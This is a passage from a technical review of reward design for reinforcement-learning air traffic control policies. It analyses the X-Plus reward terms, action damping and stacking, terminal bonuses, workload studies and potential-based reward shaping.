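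Under the listed settings, an aircraft that could stay clear of all others but never reached its goal would be penalised a fifth as much as one that left the sector. Its step penalties would add up to only 0.1 after discounting. An episode can last 1,000 steps, or more than eight hours, so discounting would reduce the time-out penalty to almost nothing. In practice, the aircraft might not have enough room to do this, since turning by 5 degrees every 30 seconds at 800 km/h produces a circle about 150 km across.

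These calculations show an incentive, not observed behaviour. Diffusion-AC reached its goal in 94.1% of episodes in the densest traffic, so it had not learned to leave the sector or circle habitually. The incentive would matter most in the minority of episodes where the policy finds no good route through, which are also the ones where a controller would most want it to keep looking for one.

### Exit levels and vertical limits

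An aircraft can leave the sector at the right point but at a level the next controller does not expect. If two controllers have agreed on flight level 300, the second may have put crossing traffic at flight level 290. An aircraft that left 1,000 feet too low would then be at the same level as that traffic.

The running example handles levels with a separate policy and this step reward:

$$r_v = e^{-|\Delta|/40} - 1$$

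Δ is the difference, in hundreds of feet, between the exit level and the selected level, which is the level the aircraft has been told to fly to. The penalty is 0.22 for a difference of 1,000 feet, 0.63 for 4,000 feet, 0.92 for 10,000 feet and 0.99 for 20,000 feet.

Unlike the centreline penalty, this curve is steepest at the target. Correcting the last 1,000 feet of error reduces the penalty by 0.22 per step, over 100 times as much as the first 1,000 feet of a 20,000-foot correction. This suits the task, because an aircraft can be a mile or two off its centreline without causing a problem, but being one level off at the exit breaks the agreement. However, the shape of the curve makes large changes hard to learn at first, because the policy moves the selected level by 1,000 feet at a time and the first few instructions of a long climb barely improve the score.

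Because the formula uses the selected level, the penalty disappears as soon as the policy has given the right instructions, even if the aircraft is still far from its exit level. At 2,000 feet per minute, the climb rate that Carvell and colleagues assume in the policy's inputs, a 20,000-foot climb takes 10 minutes and covers 80 NM at 480 knots. If the policy gave the instruction only 60 NM before the exit, the aircraft would leave the sector 5,000 feet too low, but the policy would still receive a perfect step reward. British controllers have a stricter test. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's manual, they may treat an aircraft as having reached its level once three successive altitude readings are within 200 feet of that level.

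Two things make this gap less serious. One of the policy's inputs compares the distance left before the exit with the distance the climb or descent needs, so the policy can recognise when time is running out. The penalty also applies from the first step, which encourages the policy to give the instruction immediately. For a descent, acting immediately would often bring the aircraft down earlier than a controller would choose, since airliners burn less fuel high up. No step reward refers to the top or bottom of the sector, so an instruction to fly 1,000 feet above the exit level has the same penalty whether or not that level is inside the sector.

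Li and colleagues do almost the reverse. They penalise aircraft for crossing the lateral boundary but restrict them to three levels, so a vertical excursion cannot happen. However, the goal specifies only a horizontal position, so an aircraft can finish at any of the three levels, not necessarily at the agreed exit level that the next controller depends on.

### Keeping aircraft inside narrow corridors

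A design can also keep aircraft inside a boundary without penalising them for crossing it. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) train small autonomous aircraft, which each choose their own turns and speed, to fly through corridors 0.6 km wide. An aircraft's reward rises as it approaches the corridor's entrance and, once it is inside, as it approaches the exit. It receives a bonus for completing each stage and a penalty for taking the stages in the wrong order.

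No reward term penalises an aircraft for leaving through the sides of the corridor. The corridors are straight, so the shortest way from entrance to exit lies inside, and an aircraft that makes good progress will normally stay there. Each aircraft also observes its distance from the centreline and how well its heading lines up with the corridor. The approach would probably work less well on a bent route, like some of those in X-Plus, where cutting the corner shortens the path.

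Aloor and Balakrishnan tested a single corridor, two in a row, and one that splits in two, running 100 episodes for each layout. While traversing the corridors, aircraft stayed inside them 94 to 99% of the time. In the single corridor, the figure fell from 99% with three aircraft, the number used in training, to 94% with ten. Crowding is a plausible cause, because the minimum separation of 0.3 km is half the corridor's width and leaves little room to swerve. But extra traffic did not have this effect in the split layout, where the figure was 95% with three aircraft and 96% with ten.

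Measuring excursions as a share of time is also lenient. Crossing the single 1.6 km corridor takes between 18 and 52 seconds at the permitted speeds, so 6% of that time is one to three seconds. The average could mean that every aircraft briefly left the corridor, or that about one in seventeen flew its whole length outside. The second would worry a controller much more. Carvell and colleagues instead treat staying inside as pass or fail for the whole episode, so a brief excursion counts the same as a complete departure. Neither measure records how far outside an aircraft went, although that largely determines whether it comes near traffic in a neighbouring sector.

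## Limiting the number of instructions

A policy could keep aircraft apart and inside the sector by correcting their headings every few seconds. In X-Plus, instructions take no time and no pilot has to carry them out, so only the reward discourages constant correction.

### Why instructions are scarce

Only one person can usefully speak at a time on a sector's shared frequency. In *Using Air Traffic Control Taskload Measures and Communication Events* (2002), Manning, Mills and colleagues transcribed the voice traffic from eight 20-minute recordings of sectors at the FAA's Kansas City centre. Someone was speaking 29% of the time, in conditions that expert raters considered fairly quiet. The controller's transmissions averaged 3.4 seconds, and those from pilots or other controllers averaged 2.4 seconds. An instruction therefore takes roughly 6 seconds, including the readback, in which the pilot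 repeats it so that the controller can catch mistakes.

Each instruction and its readback take about six seconds, so small corrections quickly fill the frequency. If a policy builds a 70-degree turn out of seven 10-degree turns, one per radar update, the instructions and readbacks take up about 41 of the 42 seconds those updates span, leaving too little time for any other pilot to speak. A single instruction to turn 70 degrees leaves 36 of those seconds free.

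Each instruction also interrupts the pilot, who has to recognise the call sign, read the instruction back and set the new heading or level. In X-Plus a 10-degree turn takes longer than the six seconds between updates, so a pilot told to make one at every update would get each new heading before the aircraft had reached the previous one. The controller has to choose each instruction, check the readback and make sure the aircraft complies.

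New technology may ease some of these limits. Carvell and colleagues accept this, but argue that air traffic control adopts technology slowly, partly because it is hard to require every aircraft to carry new equipment. In their view, research that ignores the limits is much less relevant in the near term.

### Instruction counts as a measure of workload

Researchers cannot measure controller workload in a simulation without people, so they count instructions instead. Research on human controllers only partly supports using this count as a measure of workload.

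Manning and colleagues asked 16 instructors, all former en-route controllers, to watch Kansas City traffic and rate the controller's workload from 1 to 7 every four minutes. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from routinely recorded data (such as the number of aircraft, handoffs and altitude changes) and from the number, length and content of voice messages. One summary measure of activity predicted the ratings as well as all the measures together. Adding the voice data improved the estimate slightly at best.

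They also cite a 1997 study by Porterfield, which found a correlation of 0.88 between the time controllers spent communicating and their workload ratings. The two findings are compatible because heavy traffic increases both communication and workload, so communication time follows workload closely without adding much to what the traffic data already show. The correlation is therefore weak support for how reward designers use instruction counts. These designers hold the traffic constant and train the policy to issue fewer instructions, and the correlation doesn't show that this would reduce a controller's workload in proportion.

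The Kansas City ratings also provide little evidence about very busy periods, when the number of instructions matters most, because the averages for each four-minute period ranged only from 2.0 to 3.5, all below the midpoint of the scale.

Instructions are also a small part of what controllers do. On average, four minutes of the recordings contained 25 transmissions but only 3.8 instructions on how to fly. The rest included readbacks, requests, advice and calls telling pilots to change frequency, and the recordings missed some of the conversation between controllers. A count that gives every instruction equal weight doesn't reflect urgency either. *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings* (Crutchfield and Rosenberg, 2007) compared several ways of predicting workload from simulated traffic, and the models that weighted each activity by its priority did best.

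Controllers can work hard at monitoring and planning without issuing any instructions. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, trained 24 students for an hour on a radar simulator, then tracked their eyes while they handled 6 or 12 aircraft at a time. The students reported more workload when there were more aircraft, and when the same number of aircraft flew a more complex pattern.

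About half the students resolved one scripted conflict involving three aircraft. Those who succeeded gave an average of 2.15 instructions, and those who failed gave 0.73. The students who failed had looked at the three aircraft for an average of 82 seconds, against 69 for those who succeeded, so Navia and colleagues conclude that most had noticed the problem but could not work out a solution. If fewer instructions meant a better score, the students who failed would score better on average than those who succeeded. Professionals would presumably fail less often, but a trained policy might well resemble these novices, since a penalty on instructions is always lowest when the policy gives none.

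*Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) describes a feedback loop in which controllers change their strategy to cope with demand, and the new strategy changes their workload.

The same paper lists the number of routes, levels and restrictions as further influences, and an instruction count includes none of them. An early turn that ensures separation adds one instruction but may save the controller several minutes of close monitoring.

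Totals also hide timing. Seven instructions spread over half an hour are easy to fit in, while seven in 42 seconds block the frequency.

### Intervals, fixed costs and caps

The simplest way to limit instructions is to let the policy act less often. Brittain and Wei chose their 12-second interval so that the situation would change noticeably between decisions, and did not mention workload. A year later, in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) kept the interval but justified it as a way to limit the number of actions sent to each aircraft. They found it was still short enough to prevent losses of separation.

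A 12-second interval limits instructions only loosely. It allows each aircraft five speed changes a minute, so ten aircraft could receive 50, which would take almost five minutes to say. That would overwhelm a controller, but it doesn't matter in the 2020 design, where the policy runs on board each aircraft and needs no radio call. A longer interval would allow fewer instructions but make reactions slower. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each get 3.2 NM closer in 12 seconds, already more than that design's 3 NM separation minimum, and 16 NM closer in a minute.

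The 2020 design also subtracts 0.001 from the reward whenever an aircraft changes speed. A loss of separation carries a penalty of 1, equal to 1,000 speed changes, so the reward does not favour reducing instructions at the expense of safety. The small penalty can still change behaviour when an aircraft has no other traffic within 10 NM. Its reward is then zero if it holds its speed and negative if it changes speed, so holding is better unless a change now would prevent a problem later.

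With the 2019 coefficients, the penalty for flying 3 to 10 NM from another aircraft is 50 to 85 times the penalty for a speed change. The 2020 paper lists one of these coefficients as 0.05 instead of 0.005, which is probably a misprint because it would reward aircraft for flying within 10 NM of each other.

In tests on three simulated sectors, the new policy changed speed much less often than an earlier one that had no such penalty. It also kept aircraft apart slightly better. On average, 29.99 to 30 of 30 aircraft left the sector without a loss of separation, compared with 29.57 to 29.95 with the earlier policy. But Brittain and colleagues changed the network as well as the reward, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in speed changes came from the penalty.

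*AAM-Gym* (Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), a testbed for research on air taxis and similar aircraft, uses the same penalty of 0.001, intended to minimise alerts. It subtracts another 0.001 at every time step to discourage hovering. A speed change therefore increases the total reward if it shortens the flight by more than one step, even when there is no conflict to resolve. The testbed can record the alert rate, which would show directly whether the penalty works, but the published experiments report only safety measures.

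Sharifi and colleagues give their delivery drones two smaller penalties, 0.0001 for any speed change and 0.00001 for choosing a different action from the one before. They are concerned that abrupt changes could destabilise a drone carrying a parcel, and they do not discuss radio time. The second penalty slightly favours consecutive changes. Five decelerations in a row incur a total penalty of 0.00052, compared with 0.0006 for five separated by periods of steady speed, because each separate deceleration involves a switch to decelerating and a switch back.

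A cap on the total number of actions, such as the running example's bonus for fewer than 30 per aircraft, gives less guidance because it rewards 1 action and 29 actions equally. Once an aircraft has gone over the limit, further actions don't change the reward.

### Action damping

Carvell and colleagues rely mainly on a step penalty that fades with time, which they call action damping:

$$r_a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n}{10} - 1 & \text{if } n < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

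Here n is the number of six-second steps since the last action, so the penalty disappears after a minute. The penalty's weight in the total reward is 0.25 for route-following, 0.3 when the policy must also avoid other aircraft, and 0.5 for climbs and descents.

Suppose the count starts at 0 on the step when the policy acts. A single turn then incurs penalties of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, which add up to 5.5. If the policy acts again before the minute is over, the count returns to 0 and the policy avoids the remaining penalties from the first turn. The table shows the total penalty for seven turns at different spacings.

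| Time between turns | Total, before weighting | Total, with the route-following weight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (every step) | −11.5 | −2.9 |
| 12 seconds | −16.9 | −4.2 |
| 30 seconds | −29.5 | −7.4 |
| 60 seconds or more | −38.5 | −9.6 |

Each of the first six turns in the burst adds a penalty of 1 before the next turn resets the count, and the last adds the full 5.5. When the turns are one minute apart, each adds the full 5.5. If the count starts at 1 instead, the totals become −9.9 for the burst and −31.5 for the spaced turns, and their ratio is almost the same.

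For a fixed number of turns, the penalty is smallest when they come as fast as possible and largest when they are at least a minute apart. A policy that turns an aircraft by 70 degrees therefore gets a much smaller penalty if it gives all seven turns at consecutive updates than if it spaces them out, which is why bursts emerge. Carvell and colleagues point out this incentive, but they also say that the penalty strongly discourages issuing commands too frequently, which is only partly right.

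Damping penalizes a burst of k turns by k + 4.5, which is 4.5 each time the policy intervenes plus 1 for each turn. This matches radio use reasonably well if the turns in a burst are eventually merged into one instruction. If they aren't merged, the penalty encourages the policy to crowd the radio frequency.

The penalty for instructions is large enough to stop small corrections. Bringing an aircraft back to its centreline takes at least two turns, one towards the line and one to straighten out, which together incur a weighted penalty of about 2.75 if they are a minute or more apart. An aircraft 2 NM off its route loses 0.105 points per step, so the correction takes about 26 steps, or two and a half minutes, to offset that penalty. At 1 NM off, it takes about ten minutes, which is most of the time the aircraft spends in the sector.

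Damping should not discourage an urgent turn. At the crossing described earlier, an early 10-degree turn improves the weighted safety reward by about 0.9 points per step. The full damping penalty for one turn is 1.65 with the weight used for avoidance, so the gain exceeds the penalty after two steps.

The formula does not specify whether the two aircraft share one count. The policy's inputs include a separate time since the last action for each aircraft, which suggests that they do not. If they did, the policy could turn the second aircraft just after the first with little penalty, even if turning it a minute later would have been better.

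### Action stacking

Damping groups the turns together, but seven turns in a row are still seven instructions. Action stacking merges them when the trained policy is in use, with no further training. At each radar update, the program does the following:

1. It gives the policy the current state and receives an action.
2. If the action is a 10-degree turn, it adds the turn to the aircraft's commanded heading but leaves every aircraft where it is.
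3. It queries the policy again with the new heading in the state.
4. It keeps adding identical turns for the same aircraft until the policy chooses "no action" or an action for the other aircraft.
5. It sends the total as one instruction, and simulated time moves on.

If an aircraft's next fix lies 70 degrees to the right, the remaining turn is 60 degrees after the first query, 50 after the second, and so on. At the eighth query, the commanded heading points at the fix, the policy chooses to do nothing, and the program issues "turn right 70 degrees".

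This works because Carvell and colleagues measure the turn to the next fix from the heading the aircraft has been told to fly, not its actual heading. The actual heading would not change while time was stopped, so the policy's input would not show that a turn had already been issued, and the policy might keep issuing turns indefinitely.

Merging should barely change the flight path. Each 10-degree turn takes longer than one step, so an aircraft that receives these instructions in consecutive steps is still turning when the next one arrives. It flies one continuous turn, as it would after a single 70-degree instruction. In the avoidance episode described earlier, the closest approach was the same with and without merging.

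With stacking, the path stays the same only if the policy chooses the same number of turns, and it makes those choices in a different situation from the one it trained in. During training, 36 seconds pass between the first and last of seven turns, so an aircraft at 480 knots covers 4.8 NM and the later choices reflect its new position. With stacking, the policy makes all seven choices from the position of the first. Carvell and colleagues argue that this causes no theoretical difficulty, because the state at each query still contains everything the policy needs. That is true, but the state may still be one that was rare in training, and neural networks are often less reliable on such inputs.

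The time since the last action is a particular concern because it is one of the policy's inputs. In training, a low value in the middle of a burst indicates that the policy has just acted and that another turn will add little penalty. Carvell and colleagues say that the repeated queries update the commanded heading, but not whether they reset the time since the last action. Without a reset, every query would look like the start of a new intervention, so the policy might stop too early.

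Other methods build longer actions into training. In the options framework, which Sutton and others introduced in 1999, a policy can choose a routine that runs until a stopping condition is met. FiGAR (2017) learns both an action and how many steps to repeat it, and TempoRL (2021) learns when to make its next decision. These methods change the learning problem because one decision can cover several time steps. A policy that committed to seven repeated turns, one every six seconds, would issue the last turn 36 seconds after the first without reacting to the traffic in between. With stacking, all the queries finish before the aircraft move, and the policy can amend the instruction six seconds later.

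FiGAR and TempoRL train a policy on the same kind of extended action that it will later use, and they can also teach it how long to wait. Stacking, by contrast, can only merge turns that damping has already pushed together. Carvell and colleagues did not test stacking against any of these methods, so its advantage over them has not been shown experimentally.

### Results for route-following

Carvell and colleagues compared stacking with letting the policy choose large turns directly. Their reference policy could turn either aircraft by 10 to 90 degrees in either direction, in steps of 10. That gave it 18 turns per aircraft and 37 actions in all, including "no action", while the standard policy had five. With ten aircraft, the reference policy would have 181 actions and the standard policy 21.

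Each policy had the same amount of training in guiding two aircraft along their routes, with no penalty when the aircraft came close to each other. The table gives the number of instructions per episode over 100 test episodes. The last column assumes that each instruction and its readback take 5.8 seconds, the Kansas City average.

| Policy | Mean instructions | Standard deviation | Radio time (minutes) |
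|---|---|---|---|
| Five actions, no damping | 113.0 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Five actions, damping | 14.5 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Five actions, damping and stacking | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 37 actions | 6.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The undamped policy repeatedly turned the aircraft left and right across the centreline. In half an hour, it gave two aircraft four times as many instructions as the Kansas City controllers gave a whole sector. At that rate, the instructions for a dozen aircraft would take more than an hour to speak every half hour. Stacking could not have helped, because it merges only identical turns and these kept changing direction.

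The damped policy gave 87% fewer instructions than the undamped one. Damping probably accounts for most of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the undamped policy also trained without the bonus for staying under 30 actions. Stacking then halved the number of instructions. At 3.6 instructions per aircraft, instructions to a dozen aircraft would take up about 14% of the radio time, which leaves room for the controller's other messages.

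Carvell and colleagues say the difference between 7.2 and 6.3 instructions is not statistically significant, citing a standard deviation of about 3. But the standard deviation measures how much single episodes vary, and the average of 100 episodes is far more precise. A standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The policy with 37 actions probably gives slightly fewer instructions, but a difference of less than one per half hour hardly matters in practice.

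The stronger argument for the small action set is that the policy learns more easily with it. The policy with 37 actions made inefficient turns and over-corrected, and it took much longer to succeed reliably, mainly because it kept giving too many instructions. The small set trained more easily even though random exploration is less likely to produce a large turn with it. A policy acting at random has a 1 in 37 chance of picking a particular 70-degree turn from the large set, but only a 1 in 78,125 chance of picking the same 10-degree turn seven times in a row from five actions. The small set seems to work because each 10-degree turn in the right direction improves the score a little, so the policy can learn a large turn one step at a time.

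Carvell and colleagues do not report the average distance from the route for the four policies, so some of the reduction in instructions may have come from following the route less closely. They also give no human baseline, which would be close to zero for this task. Airliners can follow their planned routes using their own navigation, as the aircraft in the climb experiment did, and a controller with no conflict to resolve would normally let them. The experiment is a fair test of whether stacking reduces instructions, but even 7.2 instructions is more than the situation required.

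### Merging climbs

Level changes offer more scope for merging than heading changes do. A jet that can fly above flight level 400 has about 40 levels to choose from, and the usable ones differ between aircraft types. With stacking, the policy only has to choose between climbing 1,000 feet, descending 1,000 feet and doing nothing. In the one episode that Carvell and colleagues illustrate, stacking merged 15 consecutive climbs into a single clearance to climb 15,000 feet. They give no averages for this experiment.

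As with turns, stacking hardly changes the aircraft's path. At 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft takes 30 seconds to climb 1,000 feet, so separate instructions every six seconds would also keep it climbing without a pause. But the single clearance commits the aircraft to much more airspace at once. Without stacking, the policy would take 84 seconds to give all 15 climb instructions, and the aircraft would have climbed only about 2,800 feet by then.

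In a sector with other traffic, the single clearance ensures separation only if the whole climb is free of conflicts. If another aircraft is crossing at flight level 290, a controller may first clear the climbing aircraft to 280, then clear it to continue once the other has passed. This takes two instructions instead of one, but it is the better decision. The climb experiment involved only one aircraft, so the policy never had to learn when to stop a climb partway.

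## Rewards given at the end of an episode

Step rewards score one moment at a time, but some results of a controller's work are known only once the traffic has gone, such as whether each aircraft left at its agreed exit and level, and how many instructions were given in total. Terminal rewards score these results directly. In X-Plus, they also cover the sector boundary and the total number of actions, which the step penalties do not measure.

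### Learning from one late score

Success is rare early in training. An untrained policy that picks evenly among the five X-Plus actions gives each aircraft about 120 turns in 300 steps, so it has practically no chance of staying under 30. The aircraft would also usually leave their airways. With only a terminal reward, nearly every early episode would score zero, even if some attempts were slightly better than others. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the same problem in robotics, where a flag that records only whether the robot finished can be too sparse to learn from.

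A reward at the end of the episode also makes it hard to tell which decisions raised or lowered the score. Suppose a bad turn at step 60 takes an aircraft out of the sector at step 80. The policy misses the bonus at step 300, 24 minutes and about 240 decisions after the turn. PPO's second function, which estimates the expected return, can help by showing a drop in that estimate just after the turn, but it first has to learn from the same late scores.

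In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) find that this difficulty tempts designers of self-driving cars to add step rewards for behaviour that merely looks helpful. Carvell and colleagues also rely mostly on step rewards and describe their terminal rewards as an additional "coarse success signal".

### The terminal set in X-Plus

At the end of each episode, the program checks three criteria:

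- Each aircraft reached its exit at the correct level.
- It stayed within the sector's lateral and vertical limits.
- The policy issued fewer than 30 actions per aircraft.

Each criterion passed earns 5 points, and passing all three earns another 20.

| Criteria passed | Points | Loss from failing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The agent loses 25 points for its first failure, whichever criterion it fails. This term therefore penalises sending an aircraft into a neighbouring sector as much as giving it a thirtieth small turn, although a controller would readily say which is worse.

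After one failure, the next failure lowers the reward by only 5 points. If an aircraft has already received 30 actions, a further turn that keeps it inside the sector avoids only a fifth of the penalty it would have avoided before. The terminal rewards therefore give the least incentive to prevent worse outcomes in episodes that have already started to go wrong.

The large bonus for passing all three criteria also favours gambling. A policy that always passes two criteria earns 10 points. One that passes all three with probability p and otherwise fails them all earns 35p on average, which is more than 10 whenever p exceeds 29%. Under the terminal set, a policy that fails every criterion in two episodes out of three therefore earns more on average than one that always passes two. Knox and colleagues call this kind of break-even probability an indifference point, and recommend comparing it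 with the risk that people would accept.

One reason to give a bonus for complete success is that a controller has to meet all the criteria together. If passing each criterion is independent of the others, passing one adds an average of 5 points plus 20 times the probability of passing both others. That is 10 points if the policy passes each of the others half the time, and about 21 if it passes each 90% of the time. The bonus therefore matters most when the policy is already good, so it suits the last stage of training better than the first.

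None of the criteria concerns separation, so an episode could earn all 35 points even if two aircraft passed within a mile of each other. Only the safety step reward discourages such close passes.

### The effect of discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight over about 69 steps, or seven minutes. The terminal rewards arrive after 30 minutes, so they carry very little weight at the first decisions of an episode.

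| Time of decision | Time left (minutes) | Value of all 35 points | Value of the 25 lost by a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Step 150 | 15 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Step 240 | 6 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Step 290 | 1 | 31.7 | 22.6 |

At the start of an episode, a first failure loses fewer points than a single isolated turn in the route-following experiment, which incurs a damping penalty of about 1.3 points after discounting. The whole terminal bonus is about as large as the centreline penalty for flying 0.8 NM off the route throughout the episode.

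The bottom rows overstate the exit bonus's influence, because the important decisions come earlier. Aircraft can cross the sector in the first half of the episode, so they may have left long before the bonus approaches its full value. Giving the bonus when the aircraft exits would make it worth more than four times as much at the start. A discount factor of 0.999 would also help, because 35 points would then be worth 26 at the start, but the policy would have to learn from longer and more variable sums of rewards.

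Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to training, not as part of the task. They argue that in a task with a definite end, designers should normally judge the undiscounted total. By that measure, an excursion that spoils a perfect record loses 25 points whenever it happens. PPO trains on the discounted sum, however, so at the start of the episode the final reward is worth only one-twentieth of the value in the designer's table.

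### Missing inputs

The avoidance policy's ten inputs do not include how many actions each aircraft has received or how much time is left in the episode. The time since the last action cannot serve as a clock because it stops counting at 60 seconds.

When an aircraft needs a small correction, another action does not affect the terminal reward if the aircraft has had 5 actions, but could lose 25 points if it has had 29. The policy receives the same input in both cases, so it has to respond in the same way. It can learn to act sparingly in general, but not to save its last few actions for an emergency.

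The function that estimates returns lacks the same information. Identical inputs can occur a minute or half an hour before the end of an episode and can precede a reward of 35 points or 10, so the difference looks like random noise. The input also doesn't show whether an aircraft has already made an excursion and returned, losing the bonus for a perfect record.

Carvell and colleagues kept the inputs few, because redundant ones slow training, and chose those needed to predict the next state. The missing quantities may be redundant for predicting how the aircraft will move, but they are needed to predict the reward. Adding a clock, plus an action count and a record of any excursion for each aircraft, would increase the inputs from ten to fifteen. The policy for climbs and descents has slightly more information, because its inputs show when an aircraft is running out of time to reach its exit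 level.

### The reward weights

The total reward is a weighted sum, with different weights in each experiment.

| Experiment | Centreline | Damping | Safety | Level | Terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route-following, undamped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (no action criterion) |
| Route-following | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Climbs and descents | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Route-following and avoidance | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

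The terminal set always has a weight of 1, but its criteria are harder to meet in some experiments than in others. In the climb experiment, the aircraft follows its route on its own navigation, so a lateral excursion is unlikely, and the largest possible level change, 20,000 feet, needs only 20 actions. A sensible policy therefore meets both criteria almost automatically, and the terminal set is mainly a bonus of 25 points for reaching the right level.

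Aircraft in the route-following experiment cannot change level, so the exit criterion tests only whether they reach the right point. The damped policy usually stayed far below the cap.

With avoidance added, the stacked policy averaged 81.2 actions per episode (standard deviation 13.2). Two aircraft that both stay under the cap can take at most 58 actions between them, so most episodes must have failed the action criterion. If 81.2 is the count after merging, as in the route-following results, the number of separate actions was higher. The policy probably missed the 20-point bonus in nearly every episode, leaving 5 points each for the exit and for staying inside the sector.

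The avoidance policy first trained without the safety reward, and by the end of that stage it could presumably earn the full bonus. It seems to have given up that bonus once the safety reward was added. Separation should take priority, but this means the terminal rewards did little to limit instructions in the experiment that had the most of them. The average number of instructions is also hard to reconcile with the avoidance episode that Carvell and colleagues illustrate, which needed only 7 after stacking. Either that episode is very unusual or its instructions were counted differently.

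### Tuning against the same criteria

Carvell and colleagues chose the weights by testing a range of configurations and monitoring success on the three terminal criteria. Tuning rewards by trial and error is common practice. Knox and colleagues reviewed papers on driving and found that eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted them this way until the car drove satisfactorily.

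The drawback is that the same criteria then form part of the reward, guide the choice of weights, and define the success rate that the researchers plot during training. A high success rate still shows that training achieved what it rewarded, but it is much weaker evidence of good control in general, because the researchers would have changed any weights that produced a low rate.

Choosing the configuration with the highest measured pass rate can by itself inflate the reported rate. Suppose ten configurations all have a true pass rate of 90%, and a researcher runs 100 episodes with each. The best of the ten will typically score about 95% by luck. Retesting that configuration on new episodes would remove this error, but it would not reveal a fault that the criteria ignore, such as a loss of separation.

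Tuning the reward can also bias comparisons. Knox and colleagues warn that it favours whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning, and the same reasoning applies to sets of actions. Carvell and colleagues do not specify whether they tuned the weights with five actions or 37. If they used five, the policy with 37 actions was trained with weights chosen for the policy with five, which may explain some of its trouble with the action criterion.

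*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one way to guard against this. The researchers developed a reward-design method by trying 24 configurations on four robot tasks. They then recalculated the method's ranking against other methods without those four tasks, and again without any of the seven tasks used during development. The ranking held both times. An equivalent check for X-Plus would be to fix the weights, then measure performance in a sector with a different layout, using criteria not used in the tuning.

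### Designs with other terminal rewards

Brittain and Wei use no terminal reward. Their episode ends when all 30 aircraft have left the sector, and the return is the sum of the proximity penalties. This works because the aircraft cannot leave their routes, so they all eventually reach their exits. However, Brittain and Wei list minimising delay among their objectives, and the reward does not measure it.

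Aziz and Wei also omit an arrival bonus, but reward aircraft at each step for flying near their desired speed. These rewards stop on arrival, so an aircraft that flies slowly collects them for longer. Without discounting, flying slower reduces the total reward only if the reward per step falls proportionally more than the speed. If an aircraft flying at half speed received more than half the reward per step, it would collect more in total.

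An arrival bonus encourages the aircraft to reach its goal. Aloor and Balakrishnan give it only if the aircraft has reached its goal and was not there before, so staying there does not earn the bonus again at every step.

Li and colleagues give 1 point for a safe arrival and start training in simple traffic so that this late reward is easier to find. Training begins with 3 other aircraft and a separation minimum of 4.5 km, and moves through twelve stages to 36 aircraft and 10 km. It advances a stage whenever at least 90% of the last 100 episodes succeed. Their formulas also subtract the squared distance to the goal at every step, but their list of simulator settings doesn't include this term. If the distance is in kilometres, an aircraft 10 km from its goal would lose 100 points per step, which would make the arrival reward irrelevant.

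Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) reward only the outcome of each episode in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. Their policy steers one aircraft around another that holds its course, in episodes of up to 300 one-second steps. It receives −100 for coming within 1,000 metres of the other aircraft, −10 for staying clear but failing to return to the original path, and +100 for staying clear and returning.

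Training with this design took 100 million steps, about a million episodes, and the resulting policy succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 random test runs. The sparse reward was easier to learn from because the policy controlled one aircraft, episodes averaged only about 100 steps, and each training run started with both aircraft heading for the same point, which made encounters frequent. Learning would be considerably harder in a sector with several aircraft and half-hour episodes.

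The average training score levelled off at 75, which is too low for a 98% success rate. If each episode received only one of the three end-of-episode rewards, an average of 75 would mean that 77% to 88% of episodes succeeded, depending on how the others failed. The policy was still trying random actions during training, which could explain the gap, as could training encounters that were harder than the test runs.

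The sums put a distance violation below a missed path, which is the right order, but they tolerate a lot of risk. Suppose the policy can give up on its path and take −10 for certain, or try to return and succeed with probability p, with a distance violation as the alternative. The two choices are equal when

$$100p - 100(1-p) = -10$$

so p is 45%. The reward favours trying to return even when the chance of a violation is as high as 54%. To make a risk above 1 in 1,000 unattractive, the penalty for a violation would have to be about 110,000.

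Reward functions for cars have the same weakness. Knox and colleagues could calculate comparable figures for nine of them. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked, and the other two would allow more frequent crashes than a drunk teenage driver has. Osipychev and colleagues do not rely on the reward alone for safety, because they consider a 2% failure rate too high for the system to fly without a separate safety layer.

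### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add step rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping can change which behaviour scores best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a simple case. A cyclist loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now earns 1 point in total instead of losing 2, so without discounting the cyclist does best by never reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it.

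The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that identifies which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the cyclist, without discounting, this means adding 3 points for a move towards the goal and subtracting 3 for a move away. Riding back and forth then gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards never change the best policy, and that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without more knowledge of the task.

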